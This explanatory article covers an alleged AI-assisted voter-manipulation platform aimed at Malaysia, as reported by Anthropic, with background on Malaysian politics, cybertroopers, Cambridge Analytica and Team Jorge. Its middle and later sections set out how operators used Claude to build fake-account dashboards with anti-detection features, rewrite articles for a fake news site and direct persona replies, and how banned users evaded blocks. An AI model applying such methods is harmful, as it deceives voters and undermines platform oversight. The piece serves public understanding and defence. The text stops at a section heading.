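# Malaysia's request to Anthropic over an alleged AI voter-manipulation operation

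## The case in brief, and the people and institutions in it

On 10 September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who had misused its AI model, Claude. In an entry on Malaysia, the company wrote that it had removed an account whose user ran a paid platform for manipulating Malaysian voters. It said the platform included about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site, and linked it to a technology company in Istanbul, which denied involvement. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), a regulator from which the platform's operators had allegedly sought a contract, also denied involvement and said it would seek an explanation. In mid-November Parliament heard that the commission was still asking Anthropic for information, according to The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over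 alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026). On 23 November the deputy communications minister told the lower house that the investigation had stalled because Anthropic had not answered, as Morden reported in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026).

Almost everything publicly known about how the platform works comes from that one entry, which is under a thousand words long, plus a list of indicators (technical traces, such as domains, server addresses and account names, that others can use to find the operation). Anthropic is both the source of the allegation and the company Malaysia is questioning.

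### Claude, and what its maker can see

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce writing or computer code in reply to written instructions. Anthropic offers it in several versions. People use it through a website or an app, or they connect their own software to it and pay for what they use.

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming with the model. A user describes the software they want in ordinary language, and Claude Code reads and edits the project's files, runs commands, looks at the errors and tries again. A person with modest programming skills can get a working system this way. Anthropic alleges that the user in the Malaysian case built the control panels for the fake accounts with Claude Code, so the model allegedly helped to write the operation's software as well as its propaganda text.

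Anthropic could notice any of this because Claude does not run on the customer's own computer. Each instruction travels over the internet to servers that Anthropic or a cloud partner operates, and the answer travels back. The company is therefore in a position to examine what a user asked for and what the model produced, along with details of the account and its connections. AI companies generally run automated filters over this traffic and have investigators look at the accounts that the filters flag. Of the Malaysian account, Anthropic wrote only that it found it through "our internal detections". To ban an account is simply to stop serving it. (Someone who downloads a model with public weights and runs it privately has no such company looking on, and nobody can cut that person off.)

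A ban doesn't disable software the user has already built, however, unless that software depends on Claude, and fake accounts on X stay up until X removes them. Banned users can also return. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic described one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Iranian groups that used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get past a block on their country. In another case, hackers stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks. Investigators can therefore treat the name on an account as a lead, but they still have to establish who used the account.

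### The vocabulary of influence operations

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion by deception, usually while hiding who is behind it. Influence-as-a-service is an influence operation that a private company sells to clients. A fake account is a social media account that poses as a real, independent person while someone else controls it, often along with many others. Attribution means identifying who ran an operation, which is separate from identifying who paid for it or who benefited from it.

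An invented example shows how these terms fit together. A candidate for mayor of a small town has a rival who wants to charge for parking. A marketing firm opens forty accounts in the names of residents who do not exist. For a month the accounts post about football and the weather so that they look established, which people in the trade call account warm-up. Then, in a single week, all forty complain about the parking charges. These are fake accounts, and the campaign is an influence operation. If the firm does this for anyone who pays, it is selling influence-as-a-service. A journalist then traces the accounts to the firm's office. This is a good attribution, but it does not show who hired the firm. Although the candidate benefits either way, the client may have been the candidate or a local shopkeeper who hates parking charges and never told the candidate.

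Real investigations have the same gap. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic judged that one person was producing fake news in favour of the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024, but found no proof that the party had directed or funded the work.

Anthropic gave the actor in the Malaysian case the internal label GTG-84005. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's name for anyone it catches abusing AI.) It reported "clear links" between the platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company, which it said sold access to the platform. BBS denied taking part in the operation, knowing of it or approving it, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). Anthropic did not name a client, as The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) pointed out two days after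 the report appeared. Anthropic did describe a request for one million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account, and false allegations against an opposition politician. These details suggest whom the work was meant to help, but they don't show that the prime minister, or anyone near him, ordered it or knew of it.

### Parliament and the parties

Malaysia is a federation of thirteen states and three federal territories, with a parliamentary government modeled on Britain's. Voters elect the lower house of Parliament, the Dewan Rakyat, from 222 constituencies. Each constituency elects one member, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even with well under half the vote. Extra votes in one seat don't help the party win another. Parties therefore campaign seat by seat, and a profile of the voters in each constituency is useful to any campaign, legitimate or not. Anthropic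 alleges that the platform had a targeting system of this kind for all 222 constituencies.

No coalition won a majority in the general election of November 2022. Anwar Ibrahim's alliance, Pakatan Harapan (PH, "Alliance of Hope"), won the most seats. He became prime minister, leading what Malaysians call the unity government, which included several of his former opponents. The most important of these is Barisan Nasional (BN, "National Front"). Its leading party, UMNO, headed every Malaysian government from independence in 1957 until 2018.

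By seat count, this government is secure. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia GE16*, put Anwar's support in early September at 150 members. Three seats were vacant, so a majority was 110 votes. If all 30 BN members withdrew their support, Anwar would still have 120. To bring him down, BN would need others to withdraw too, such as the 23 members of the coalition that governs the state of Sarawak on Borneo.

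The Islamist party PAS leads the main opposition coalition, Perikatan Nasional (PN, "National Alliance"). Hamzah Zainudin, the MP for Larut, became Opposition Leader again on 18 June 2026, according to The Star's *Speaker confirms Hamzah's return as opposition leader* (2026).

BN sits in Anwar's cabinet, but in 2026 it also allied with the opposition to fight state elections against his alliance. BN did well in Johor in July and in Negeri Sembilan in August. On 14 November BN and PN won 24 of the 28 seats in Melaka, with BN taking 21 of them, according to unofficial results in AsiaOne's *Setback for Anwar's coalition as BN-PN sweeps 24 of 28 seats* (2026). BN's chairman, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, who is also a deputy prime minister, has promised that BN will stay in the unity government until Parliament is dissolved and then leave, according to The Straits Times' *Barisan Nasional to leave unity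 govt once Parliament is dissolved* (2026). In late November BN was still bargaining with PN over seats for the general election and had not committed to any pact, according to analysts in CNA's *Ahead of Malaysia's next general election* (2026).

BN's communications director was one of the first politicians to demand answers from the communications minister about the Anthropic report, so criticism of the government over the report has not come only from the opposition.

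### Race, religion and royalty

Malaysians call race, religion and royalty "the 3R". Anthropic wrote that the platform used census data and millions of voter records to target these three subjects.

About 70% of Malaysian citizens are Malays or members of other indigenous groups, somewhat under a quarter are of Chinese descent, and about 7% are of Indian descent. Race, religion and royalty are hard to keep apart because the constitution ties them together. It defines a Malay partly as someone who professes Islam, and it makes Islam the religion of the federation while allowing others. It also recognises a "special position" of the Malays and the natives of Sabah and Sarawak, which is the basis for reserving shares of public-service posts, scholarships and business permits for them. The king is responsible for protecting that position. Nine of the states have hereditary rulers, who head the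 Islamic faith in their own states and choose the king from among themselves for a five-year term. A quarrel over university places can therefore quickly become a quarrel about Islam or about the respect due to a sultan.

Party politics follows some of the same divisions. UMNO and PAS compete mainly for Malay votes. The Democratic Action Party (DAP), a large party in Anwar's alliance, draws much of its support from urban Chinese and Indian voters. The Malaysian Chinese Association (MCA) belongs to BN.

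After the general election of May 1969, fighting between Malays and Chinese in Kuala Lumpur killed 196 people by the official count, and many historians believe the true number was higher. The government declared an emergency and suspended Parliament until 1971. When Parliament met again, it amended the constitution to allow laws against questioning the special position of the Malays, the sovereignty of the rulers and certain related provisions. Malaysian authorities still treat inflammatory posts on the 3R as a matter of public order.

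Anwar complained in a television interview on 25 November 2026 that social media made it easy for people to pose as experts and offer religious interpretations for political ends, according to Malaysiakini's *GE16 likely before or after National Day 2027, says PM* (2026). He urged viewers to check the evidence behind such claims, including those from politicians like himself. He was speaking generally, but his complaint would also apply to a fake account that poses as a pious neighbour.

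### When Malaysia votes

Malaysia's next general election will be its sixteenth, known as GE16. A Parliament lasts five years from its first sitting unless the king dissolves it sooner at the prime minister's request. The present Parliament first sat on 19 December 2022, so it will dissolve automatically on 19 December 2027. The election must be held within 60 days of dissolution, so the last possible date is 17 February 2028.

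In practice the deadline is a little earlier. Teoh said the last workable time for the election was January 2028, because Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan both fall at the end of that month. In the interview of 25 November, Anwar said the election had to take place before February 2028. He expected it shortly before or after National Day, 31 August 2027. He had not called it yet, and he asked people to be patient.

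The accusation therefore came about a year before the likely polling day, but much closer to the state elections. Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Johor and Negeri Sembilan both voted in that period, but the report's entry on Malaysia refers to parliamentary constituencies and does not link the platform to any particular election.

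### The regulator and its ministers

The MCMC (SKMM in Malay) is the public body that regulates telecommunications, broadcasting and online services in Malaysia. It licenses companies in those industries, takes complaints about online content and asks social media platforms to remove material. A separate body, the Election Commission, runs elections.

The commission answers to the Ministry of Communications. The minister is Fahmi Fadzil, a member of Anwar's party within PH, and his deputy is Teo Nie Ching of the DAP. At the start of November, Fahmi confirmed that the MCMC was seeking information from Anthropic (The Star, *MCMC quizzing Anthropic on voter manipulation claim, says Fahmi*, 2026). Teo gave the government's answer in the Dewan Rakyat on 23 November.

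The MCMC reports to ministers from the prime minister's alliance, which is awkward because it is looking into a platform that allegedly inflated the prime minister's popularity online. Critics had also accused the commission of serving as a political tool in its handling of online content. *MCMC alat politik?* (Akmal, 2026) reports that Fahmi rejected that charge in an interview on 24 September. He argued that the platforms make the final decision on any request to remove content, and that even a complaint from him to the MCMC would not necessarily bring a post down. His point about removals is fair, but it does not address how the commission chooses which posts to complain about or how hard it pursues an inquiry.

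The commission has its own reason to want the record clear, because the allegation mentions it. Anthropic wrote that the actor had "pursued a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator" and that it found no evidence of success. The summary of CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) went slightly further than Anthropic did, stating that the actor had pursued the contract "unsuccessfully". In a statement on 11 September, quoted in Haizan's *Laporan Anthropic* (2026), the MCMC said that the matters in the report were not part of its functions or mandate and that it had taken no part in any such activity or dealings.

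## Paid and organised online manipulation before 2026

Malaysian political parties were paying people to post for them more than a decade before Claude existed. Malaysians call these people cybertroopers, or "cytros". Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* noted a "palpable increase" in them and described them as commentators paid by the government and political parties to attack opponents on blogs and social media.

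According to The Edge Malaysia (2017), BN largely ignored the internet in the 2008 general election, while opposition parties used it to reach discontented voters. By 2017 the prime minister, Najib Razak of UMNO, was telling his coalition's social media activists that "it is now time to attack". It is ordinary politics for a party leader to rally supporters in public, but in cybertrooping the audience doesn't know that the person posting is working for a party.

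Cheong's *Cybertrooping and the online manipulation of political communication in Malaysia* (2020), a doctoral thesis from the University of Nottingham, examines 125 emails that carried instructions to cybertroopers before the 2013 general election. Cheong argues that parties or the state covertly organised the work. Emails like these are better than most evidence on the subject because they record orders being given.

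Nobody has a good count of the cybertroopers. The Oxford Internet Institute, part of Oxford University, estimated in 2019 that Malaysia had between 50 and 2,000 people with formal training in the work, according to SAYS, a Malaysian news site. The Oxford researchers relied heavily on news reports and local experts, so their figure is a rough grading of capacity rather than a headcount. In the next edition of their report, they found organised manipulation in 81 countries, up from 70. Malay Mail (2021) reported that the Malaysian teams employed full-time staff.

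People who post manipulative content often do not plan the campaigns themselves. Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication for advertisers, summarised a report that describes public relations firms, consultancies and contractors, some of them foreign, as intermediaries in the Malaysian trade. These firms study the political situation, devise a strategy to suit the client, and produce the text, graphics and videos. Cybertroopers, hardliners and bots (automated accounts) then spread the material. An investigator who identifies a cybertrooper may therefore still have to trace the firm and then its client.

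### Cambridge Analytica and the 2013 election

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy whose parent company was the SCL Group, closed in May 2018 after journalists revealed that it had exploited personal data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. The New Straits Times (2018) reported that the company said on its website that it had helped BN in the northern Malaysian state of Kedah in 2013 with targeted messages about school improvements. The company said BN had won back the state as a result, with 21 of the 36 state seats and 10 of the 15 parliamentary seats.

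An undercover investigation in Britain turned the claim into a Malaysian scandal in March 2018. For Channel 4 News' *Revealed* (2018), a reporter posed as a fixer for a rich client who wanted to get candidates elected in Sri Lanka, and secretly filmed the firm's executives in London hotels between November 2017 and January 2018. One executive, Mark Turnbull, told the reporter, "We've done it in Mexico, we've done it in Malaysia", according to Malaysiakini. His colleague had just described using data to profile people and send them targeted messages. Both men were trying to win a contract, so there is good reason to doubt their boasts. The firm told Channel 4 that it did not use untrue material, and that it routinely held such conversations to draw out a client's unethical intentions.

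Najib's office denied that BN or any part of the government had hired or paid either company. It added that SCL's representative in the country had confirmed giving the 2013 advice personally to Mukhriz Mahathir. Mukhriz led UMNO in Kedah in 2013 and became the state's chief minister after the election. By the time of the denial in 2018, he was deputy president of an opposition party, and a general election was weeks away.

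The representative was Azrin Zizal, Mukhriz's former media officer. Mukhriz replied on Twitter that Azrin had worked for him at the trade ministry between 2009 and 2013, and not as an agent of SCL or Cambridge Analytica (Malay Mail, 2018). According to Malaysiakini, each man then accused the other of lying, and Azrin credited his own advice for six extra parliamentary seats. The two accounts differ on who received the advice, but if Mukhriz did, it also served BN, because he was leading BN's campaign in the state.

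On the eve of the May 2018 election, Sarawak Report's *Najib ‘Lied’ About UMNO Links To SCL/Cambridge Analytica!* (2018) described leaked papers showing that SCL had pitched UMNO a plan in October 2016 for winning 40 key seats. Brittany Kaiser, a former director of business development at Cambridge Analytica, released more emails in January 2020. Malaysiakini's *SB cited as data source for Cambridge Analytica campaign for BN* (2020) named the seats, 27 for BN to hold and 13 to recapture. The proposed data sources included the Special Branch (the police intelligence arm) and Petronas (the national oil company). Petronas had been the subject of an earlier SCL project, worth about US$2 million, to manage opinion in Sabah and Sarawak.

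The emails also describe how the firm tried to win over Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, a deputy prime minister both then and now. But they record what its salesmen hoped for, and Malaysiakini found it unclear what the firm had put in place before the election. Berkshire Media, a Malaysian analytics company, said in response to the leak that SCL's commercial unit had approached it in 2014, according to Malaysiakini. An activist from a campaign to spoil ballots, which was compared in the leaked papers to Cambridge Analytica's work elsewhere, said that nobody in his movement had worked for either company.

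This affair established that a foreign vendor was offering to help Malaysian politicians persuade voters in individual constituencies as early as 2016, but no one counted any fake accounts in it. BN may not have needed the help. An UMNO leader told a researcher for Tactical Tech's *Malaysia*, a study of voter data in the 2018 election, that the party had used personal data from government agencies to persuade individual voters.

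### The Twitter bots of April 2018

Almost four weeks before the 2018 election, thousands of Twitter accounts began posting the hashtags #SayNOtoPH and #KalahkanPakatan ("defeat Pakatan") against Pakatan Harapan, then in opposition. DFRLab, the digital forensics lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced the campaign to 12 April in *#BotSpot* (2018). By 20 April, some 17,600 accounts had used the hashtags about 44,100 times.

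DFRLab analysed public tweets with a commercial monitoring tool, which gave more than 98% of the accounts a low "authority score", a measure of activity and influence. This is weak evidence on its own, because many real people have few followers and would also score low. But most of the accounts also had names made of jumbled letters and numbers, and most of the tweets followed one template, with the two hashtags and then tags for 13 to 16 other users. One account posted the same BN graphic in 28 of its 31 tweets. The ten most active accounts were created within three days of each other in October 2017, and nine of them had Russian-looking names in Cyrillic. DFRLab interpreted this as a sign that the organiser had bought the accounts from Russian-speaking dealers, not as a sign of Russian interference.

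There was less evidence about who was responsible. The tweets carried pictures from BN events in the same style as BN's official graphics, and many of the graphics credited UMNO's information technology department, according to a Reuters report carried by Malaysiakini. DFRLab thought BN or its supporters were the likely source but said it could not be confident, since anyone could have copied the images. UMNO's technology bureau said it was not behind the bots and did not know who was, according to Geo News (2018). The communications minister at the time said anybody could use bots anonymously and that regulators would look into the matter if they received complaints.

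BN lost the election, and the campaign seems to have been a waste of money. Most of the bots' few followers were other bots, so the hashtags hardly spread to real users, and DFRLab judged that they were unlikely to have had any real impact.

### The network Meta linked to the police

In August 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had removed a Malaysian "troll farm", a group of people working side by side to run fake accounts. The network had 596 Facebook accounts, 180 pages, 11 groups and 72 Instagram accounts, according to Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022). About 427,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages, but Meta did not say how many belonged to real people. The operators had spent around $6,000 on advertising, mostly in ringgit.

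The network posted memes in Malay that supported the government, then led by an UMNO prime minister. It accused the government's critics of corruption and promoted the police. Some of its pages posed as independent news outlets. The fake profiles were rudimentary, and Meta's automated systems had already caught a number of them. Some used stolen photographs. Posting increased on weekdays and paused for lunch, as it would if posting were a job.

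Meta began with a lead from researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina, who had noticed a small part of the activity and suspected that it came from China. Meta's investigators concluded that it came from Malaysia and found "links to the Royal Malaysia Police". They probably reached a different answer because a platform can examine the devices and connections behind an account, which outside researchers can't. Meta did not say what the links were, or whether senior officers had ordered the work or a few employees had done it on their own. The police denied any involvement, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Royal Malaysia Police denies link to troll farm alleged by Meta*. The public had no means of testing Meta's conclusion or the denial.

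Cybertroopers returned for the general election that November. GNET, an academic network that studies extremism and technology, reported that BN, PN, PAS and a smaller party, Pejuang, openly used them. While the choice of prime minister was in dispute after the vote, hateful videos spread among young people on TikTok under the tag #13Mei, a reference to the violence of May 1969. Posts on Twitter accused Anwar of being an American or Israeli agent. GNET did not attribute all of this to paid operators, and much of it may have come from people who sincerely held these views.

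Suspicions about artificial support for politicians continued after Anwar took office. Morden placed the stalled inquiry of November 2026 in the context of earlier reports of coordinated efforts to amplify political support. Koh (2026), in *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds*, also treated the Anthropic case as a continuation of existing efforts, "now augmented with AI".

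### Influence for sale

Private firms ran similar networks for money in other countries. In the report that covered the Malaysian police, Meta also described 259 Facebook accounts and 107 Instagram accounts that it linked to Mind Force, a public relations firm in Israel. The accounts targeted Angola, Nigeria and Gaza, using fictitious charities and news organisations as cover. Meta found that the operators had apparently bought fake likes for their own posts, partly to impress their clients.

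In February 2023, about thirty news organisations coordinated by the French non-profit Forbidden Stories published an investigation of one such supplier, a group of Israeli contractors. Three reporters from Radio France and the Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker had secretly filmed the group between July and December 2022, while posing as consultants for a client who wanted to delay an election in an African country. The group's leader, Tal Hanan, a former special forces operative, used the alias "Jorge", and the journalists called the group Team Jorge. Hanan told the reporters he had worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns and succeeded in 27. He quoted between €6 million and €15 million for interfering in an election.

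Hanan demonstrated software called Advanced Impact Media Solutions, or AIMS, which he said controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles. To make a new one, he picked a nationality and a gender from a menu and matched a name to a photograph. Each profile could have accounts on several services, including Twitter, Facebook, Gmail and Telegram, and a few had credit cards or Airbnb accounts. This made them much harder to dismiss than the bots of 2018, because somebody who checked a suspicious Twitter user would find the same person elsewhere with an ordinary-looking history. Hanan said that history mattered because once a profile had credibility, "then you can manipulate". He also described a "blogger machine" that created websites for the profiles to share.

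The reporters tested Hanan by asking him to spread a rumour that Emmanuel, an emu famous on social media, had died, and watched the fake accounts push the hashtag. By following those accounts, they connected the software to other campaigns in about twenty countries, most of them over commercial disputes. After they shared a sample with Meta, the company removed the related accounts from Facebook. The software therefore worked, but Hanan is the only source for the 27 victories. The Guardian, one of the partners, also reported from leaked emails that his team had worked alongside Cambridge Analytica on Nigeria's 2015 presidential election. Hanan denied any wrongdoing.

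Smaller buyers could use cheaper commercial services that sell engagement on social media posts. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that studies propaganda, tests these services in a yearly experiment. Its staff write fake, non-political posts, buy engagement for them and see what the platforms remove. In the sixth round, two and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they found that the services were still widely available.

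Anthropic reported its first case of influence-as-a-service in April 2025. Its report *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described an operator who ran more than a hundred accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The researchers identified at least four campaigns, according to The Hacker News (2025). One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. The others dealt with energy security for European readers, cultural identity for Iranians, and politicians in Kenya. Anthropic considered the messages typical of state-backed campaigns but did not confirm that a state was involved. It named neither the operator nor the clients, so their side of the story is missing.

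The operator kept a structured record of each fake persona's political views, engagement history and assigned themes. When a persona came across a real user's post, Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it, according to the client's aims. Claude wrote any comments in the persona's voice and language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting pictures. The personas had instructions to respond with humour or sarcasm when other users accused them of being bots.

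The option to ignore a post is important because a persona that skips most posts and says something relevant about a few behaves much more like a normal user. The 2018 bots gave themselves away by posting the same thing at every opportunity. Anthropic reported that the operation's accounts had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts and that nothing they posted went viral. The operator was apparently aiming for long, moderate conversations. Engaging with an account may only mean liking one of its posts, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people read the operation's posts or believed them.

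### What the cases shared, and the work left for people

Investigators in most of these cases learned far more about the methods than about the customers. They inferred political sympathies from the content, and the organisations they suspected denied involvement. The evidence about Malaysia came largely from British journalists, American researchers, an American platform and a former employee of a British firm. Constituency targeting, fake accounts in bulk and AI-written replies had all appeared by the spring of 2025, though in separate operations. Anthropic later alleged that one vendor had combined them in a product for Malaysian elections.

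The need for staff changed over the same period. A St Petersburg troll farm that Meta removed in 2022 relied on people to do the work by hand. According to the Russian outlet Fontanka, whose reporting Meta cited, it employed several hundred people at about $440 a month, divided them into teams by platform and expected 200 posts a day from them. Some of these employees slipped in comments supporting Ukraine. Bots cost less and followed instructions more reliably, but they could only repeat themselves. In the 2025 network, Claude did much of what those employees had done, reading posts, deciding whether to answer them and writing suitable replies.

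People still had to find clients, agree on their aims, design personas, obtain accounts and replace any that the platforms removed. Large operations also kept hiring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on covert campaigns. Judging by those reports, the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, even though it also ran AI models on its own computers. Its tactics included forging documents and impersonating American officials to frighten critics. Across the operations it examined, OpenAI also found that AI-written posts from a single batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending largely on how popular the posting account already was. Operators who generated text with AI therefore still had to build or buy an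 audience.

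## How the platform worked, according to Anthropic

Anthropic described GTG-84005's product as one commercial platform that covered every stage of an influence operation, from choosing target voters to spreading false stories. The operators passed it off as a defensive tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation. Anthropic wrote that they marketed it in their own documentation as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

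The cover story was practical because people who fight disinformation also need to follow thousands of accounts, chart how posts spread and study the subjects that divide the public, so much of the same software could serve either purpose. A regulator of online content would be a natural customer for the defensive version. Anthropic did not say which version the operators had in mind when they pursued a contract with the MCMC.

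Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but does not say when the work on Malaysia began or when Anthropic banned the account. Someone registered the domain of the platform's news site on 10 May 2026, and a linked YouTube channel posted its only video a few weeks later. Since Claude rewrote articles for the site, the ban probably came after 10 May. The work on voter profiles or fake accounts could have started much earlier. Anthropic found that its influence cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but not Fable or Mythos, its most capable models.

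Anthropic could see how the platform was built much better than how it was used. The company wrote that it generally loses visibility into influence operations once they are live. After that, it relies on public traces, data from other companies and whatever the operators recorded about themselves.

### A profile of every constituency

According to Anthropic, the operators used Claude to build a targeting system for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They supplied real census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, and focused the system on race, religion and royalty. Anthropic did not publish a profile or explain how the system turned the data into targets.

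Ordinary campaigns use the same general method. Electoral rolls list who can vote in each seat, census figures break down residents by age, ethnicity and religion, and past results show how close the last contest was. Once a program has matched these data by constituency, a campaign can sort the seats by any of them. Suppose a seat has a small Malay majority and a large Chinese minority, and the government holds it by 2,000 votes. A profile would show an operator that the sitting member needs votes from both groups, and that a quarrel over school funding might drive one of them away.

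A party's data team could do all of this without AI, given a database and enough time, and many do. Claude apparently wrote the software, which saved the operators from hiring programmers. The operators still had to find the data and decide how to use it, and they allegedly chose the subjects most likely to cause anger.

It is less clear how the profiles fed into the rest of the platform. Posts on X are public, so a fake account can't show them only to people in one constituency. The operators might have used the profiles to choose topics for their accounts' posts, or sold the profiles to campaigns as a separate service. Anthropic reported neither, so the targeting system may have been less useful in practice than a sales presentation would suggest.

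### Where the voter records could have come from

Anthropic did not identify the source of the voter records either. The question was still open on 23 November, when the MCMC had no new information to advance its investigation, Morden reported.

The operators may have bought the electoral rolls, which Malaysia's Election Commission sells. Before the 2022 Johor state election, the commission said that regulations from 2002 allowed it to sell the roll on paper and in electronic form, according to The Star's *Johor polls* (2022). Before the 2025 Sabah state election, it put a roll of 1,784,843 voters on sale, according to The Vibes' *Sabah state election to cost RM116.8 million says EC chair* (2025).

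Price is no obstacle to obtaining the electoral roll. According to Chief Chapree's 2021 article *Database Seller Strikes Again*, on the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET, the complete roll for the 2018 general election cost RM60,520.20 (roughly US$15,000) and covered 14,940,624 voters, which is less than half a sen per voter.

Accounts differ on who may buy it. Chief Chapree wrote that only a select group of organisations, such as political parties, could get the roll. Hamzah Zainudin, now the Opposition Leader, was caretaker home minister in November 2022 when he said that any individual could buy it, according to Sinar Daily's *Electoral roll can be bought from EC* (2022). If the narrower version is right, a foreign vendor would have needed a Malaysian organisation to buy the roll or pass it on. (Whether the law permits this use of the roll is a separate matter.)

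Stolen data is another possibility. In February 2021 a seller on an online marketplace claimed to have the records of 10 million Malaysian voters and offered them for cryptocurrency. Chief Chapree reported that the seller advertised names, identity card numbers and addresses, and that screenshots in the listing also showed each voter's constituency. The records were sorted by year of birth, from 1950 to 1996.

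Two more databases appeared in 2022. One reportedly came from MySPR, the Election Commission's website for voters, and held details of more than 800,000 users, including selfies and pictures of their identity cards, according to SAYS's *Selfies & MyKad Images Of 800,000 Malaysians Allegedly Being Sold Online*. It was too small to account for "millions of voter records" by itself. The other allegedly held data on 22.5 million people, taken from the National Registration Department, which issues identity cards. SoyaCincau, a Malaysian technology site, reported that Hamzah denied the data had come from the department. These reports largely repeat the sellers' own descriptions, and sellers of stolen data have reason to exaggerate.

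A client could also have supplied the records. Parties routinely hold copies of the electoral roll, and UMNO reportedly also used government data in 2018. But no public evidence points to a party in this case.

The contents of the records would narrow this down. Hamzah said a list with voters' phone numbers had not come from the Election Commission, according to Sinar Daily. The age of the records would help too, because the commission updates the roll every month. In the May 2026 supplement, it added 40,139 new voters and recorded 23,902 who had moved to another constituency, according to Bernama (2026), the national news agency. The database offered in 2021 would contain nobody born after 1996, while a roll bought in 2026 would include people who had just turned 18. Even with a modest sample, an investigator could estimate when someone made the copy from the youngest voters and the latest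 changes of address.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has such a sample. Koh wrote that the operators fed the census and electoral data into Claude. Anthropic itself wrote that the operators had "ingested" the data, which could mean that they loaded it into their platform. Claude Code can write a program that loads a million records without reading those records itself. If the operators used it that way, only the program and perhaps a few test rows would have passed through Anthropic's servers.

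### The fake accounts and the view counter

Anthropic counted about a thousand fake accounts on X. Claude helped write the software that ran them, including an account warm-up routine and features meant to stop X from detecting the accounts. Social media companies generally look for signs that many accounts have one owner, such as a shared connection or identical behaviour. The software regularly changed some of the technical traces that could link the accounts.

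Warm-up can't change an account's creation date, however, and operators who need many accounts tend to acquire them in bulk, so the creation dates often cluster. The busiest anti-Pakatan bots of 2018 showed this pattern. In another case in its September report, Anthropic found more than 250 commenting accounts, most of them created in June and July 2025.

The Malaysian accounts seem to have been used for simpler tasks than the personas Anthropic reported in April 2025, which replied to real users' posts. Anthropic described accounts built to inflate engagement figures, and published pictures of some that reposted and shared the platform's content. It did not report that they conversed with real users, or say where the operators got a thousand accounts.

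The operators built dashboards with Claude Code to control and measure the accounts. According to Anthropic, a user could set the total number of artificial views for each account or post that a client wanted to promote, and the dashboard tracked the resulting likes and views. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

Anthropic did not explain how the platform produced the views. If the thousand accounts were the only source, a million views would take a thousand from each. A program that loads pages all day might generate that many, but the pattern would be easy for X to spot. The operators could instead have bought the views from a service that sells engagement, or they could have failed to deliver them.

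The dashboard for one senior government official's account showed figures in the millions. Anthropic warned that these figures came from the operators' own tools and that it could not verify them. A vendor of artificial popularity benefits from showing clients large figures, which they cannot easily check.

### Malaysia Pulse

The platform also had its own news site, Malaysia Pulse. Anthropic wrote that the site's software copied articles from legitimate Malaysian outlets, had Claude rewrite them several times and published the results under the names of journalists who did not exist.

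The following example is invented, because Anthropic did not publish a rewritten article beside its source. A Malaysian newspaper reports that the government will change a fuel subsidy. The software collects the text, has Claude rewrite it, and sends the new version back for another round. After several rounds, the facts may be much the same, but few of the newspaper's sentences remain, and a search for its wording would probably not lead back to it. The software then adds a byline, perhaps "Aisyah Rahman, political correspondent", and the article appears on Malaysia Pulse as the site's own reporting.

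According to Anthropic, Malaysia Pulse also republished articles from the Russia-based outlets TV BRICS, Sputnik and RIA, and from the Chinese state outlets Xinhua and CGTN. The operation removed references to these outlets and presented the articles as independent Malaysian journalism. Malaysian newspapers openly print Xinhua reports, and readers can see from the credit that they are getting Beijing's view. But if Malaysia Pulse ran a favourable Xinhua report on a Chinese company's investment in a Malaysian port without that credit, readers would think that a local journalist had looked at the investment and approved of it.

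This does not mean that Russia or China was a client. Anthropic did not report any link between the platform and either government. State news agencies publish a lot of free material in English, which a site with no reporters can use to fill its pages.

Anthropic did not say how many articles Malaysia Pulse published or how much the rewriting changed their political slant. It gave more detail about a larger operation, which it traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. That operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. Its software prompted Claude to return each article in a fixed format and at an exact length, so that no one had to edit it before publication. Each article also had to include three or four links to others on the same site, to improve the site's search ranking.

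Anthropic found that the French operation's rewriting was plainly political. It slanted a single story in opposite directions for different audiences, or added a political angle to a story that had none. Malaysia Pulse may have done the same. But its operators could also have used harmless articles to make the site look established, much as warm-up does for a fake account, because a false story is more convincing on a site that already has a few hundred true ones.

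Malaysia had seen fake local news sites run by companies before. *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites* (2024), from the Singapore institute RSIS, examined five sites that posed as independent outlets from Singapore, Indonesia, Turkey and Malaysia, including one called Malay Daily. It used public traces and circumstantial evidence to study the role of Shanghai Haixun, a Chinese public relations company. Claude could give the operators of Malaysia Pulse a supply of fresh text without a staff of writers, but they still had to set up the site, choose its sources and write the instructions.

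### The false dossiers

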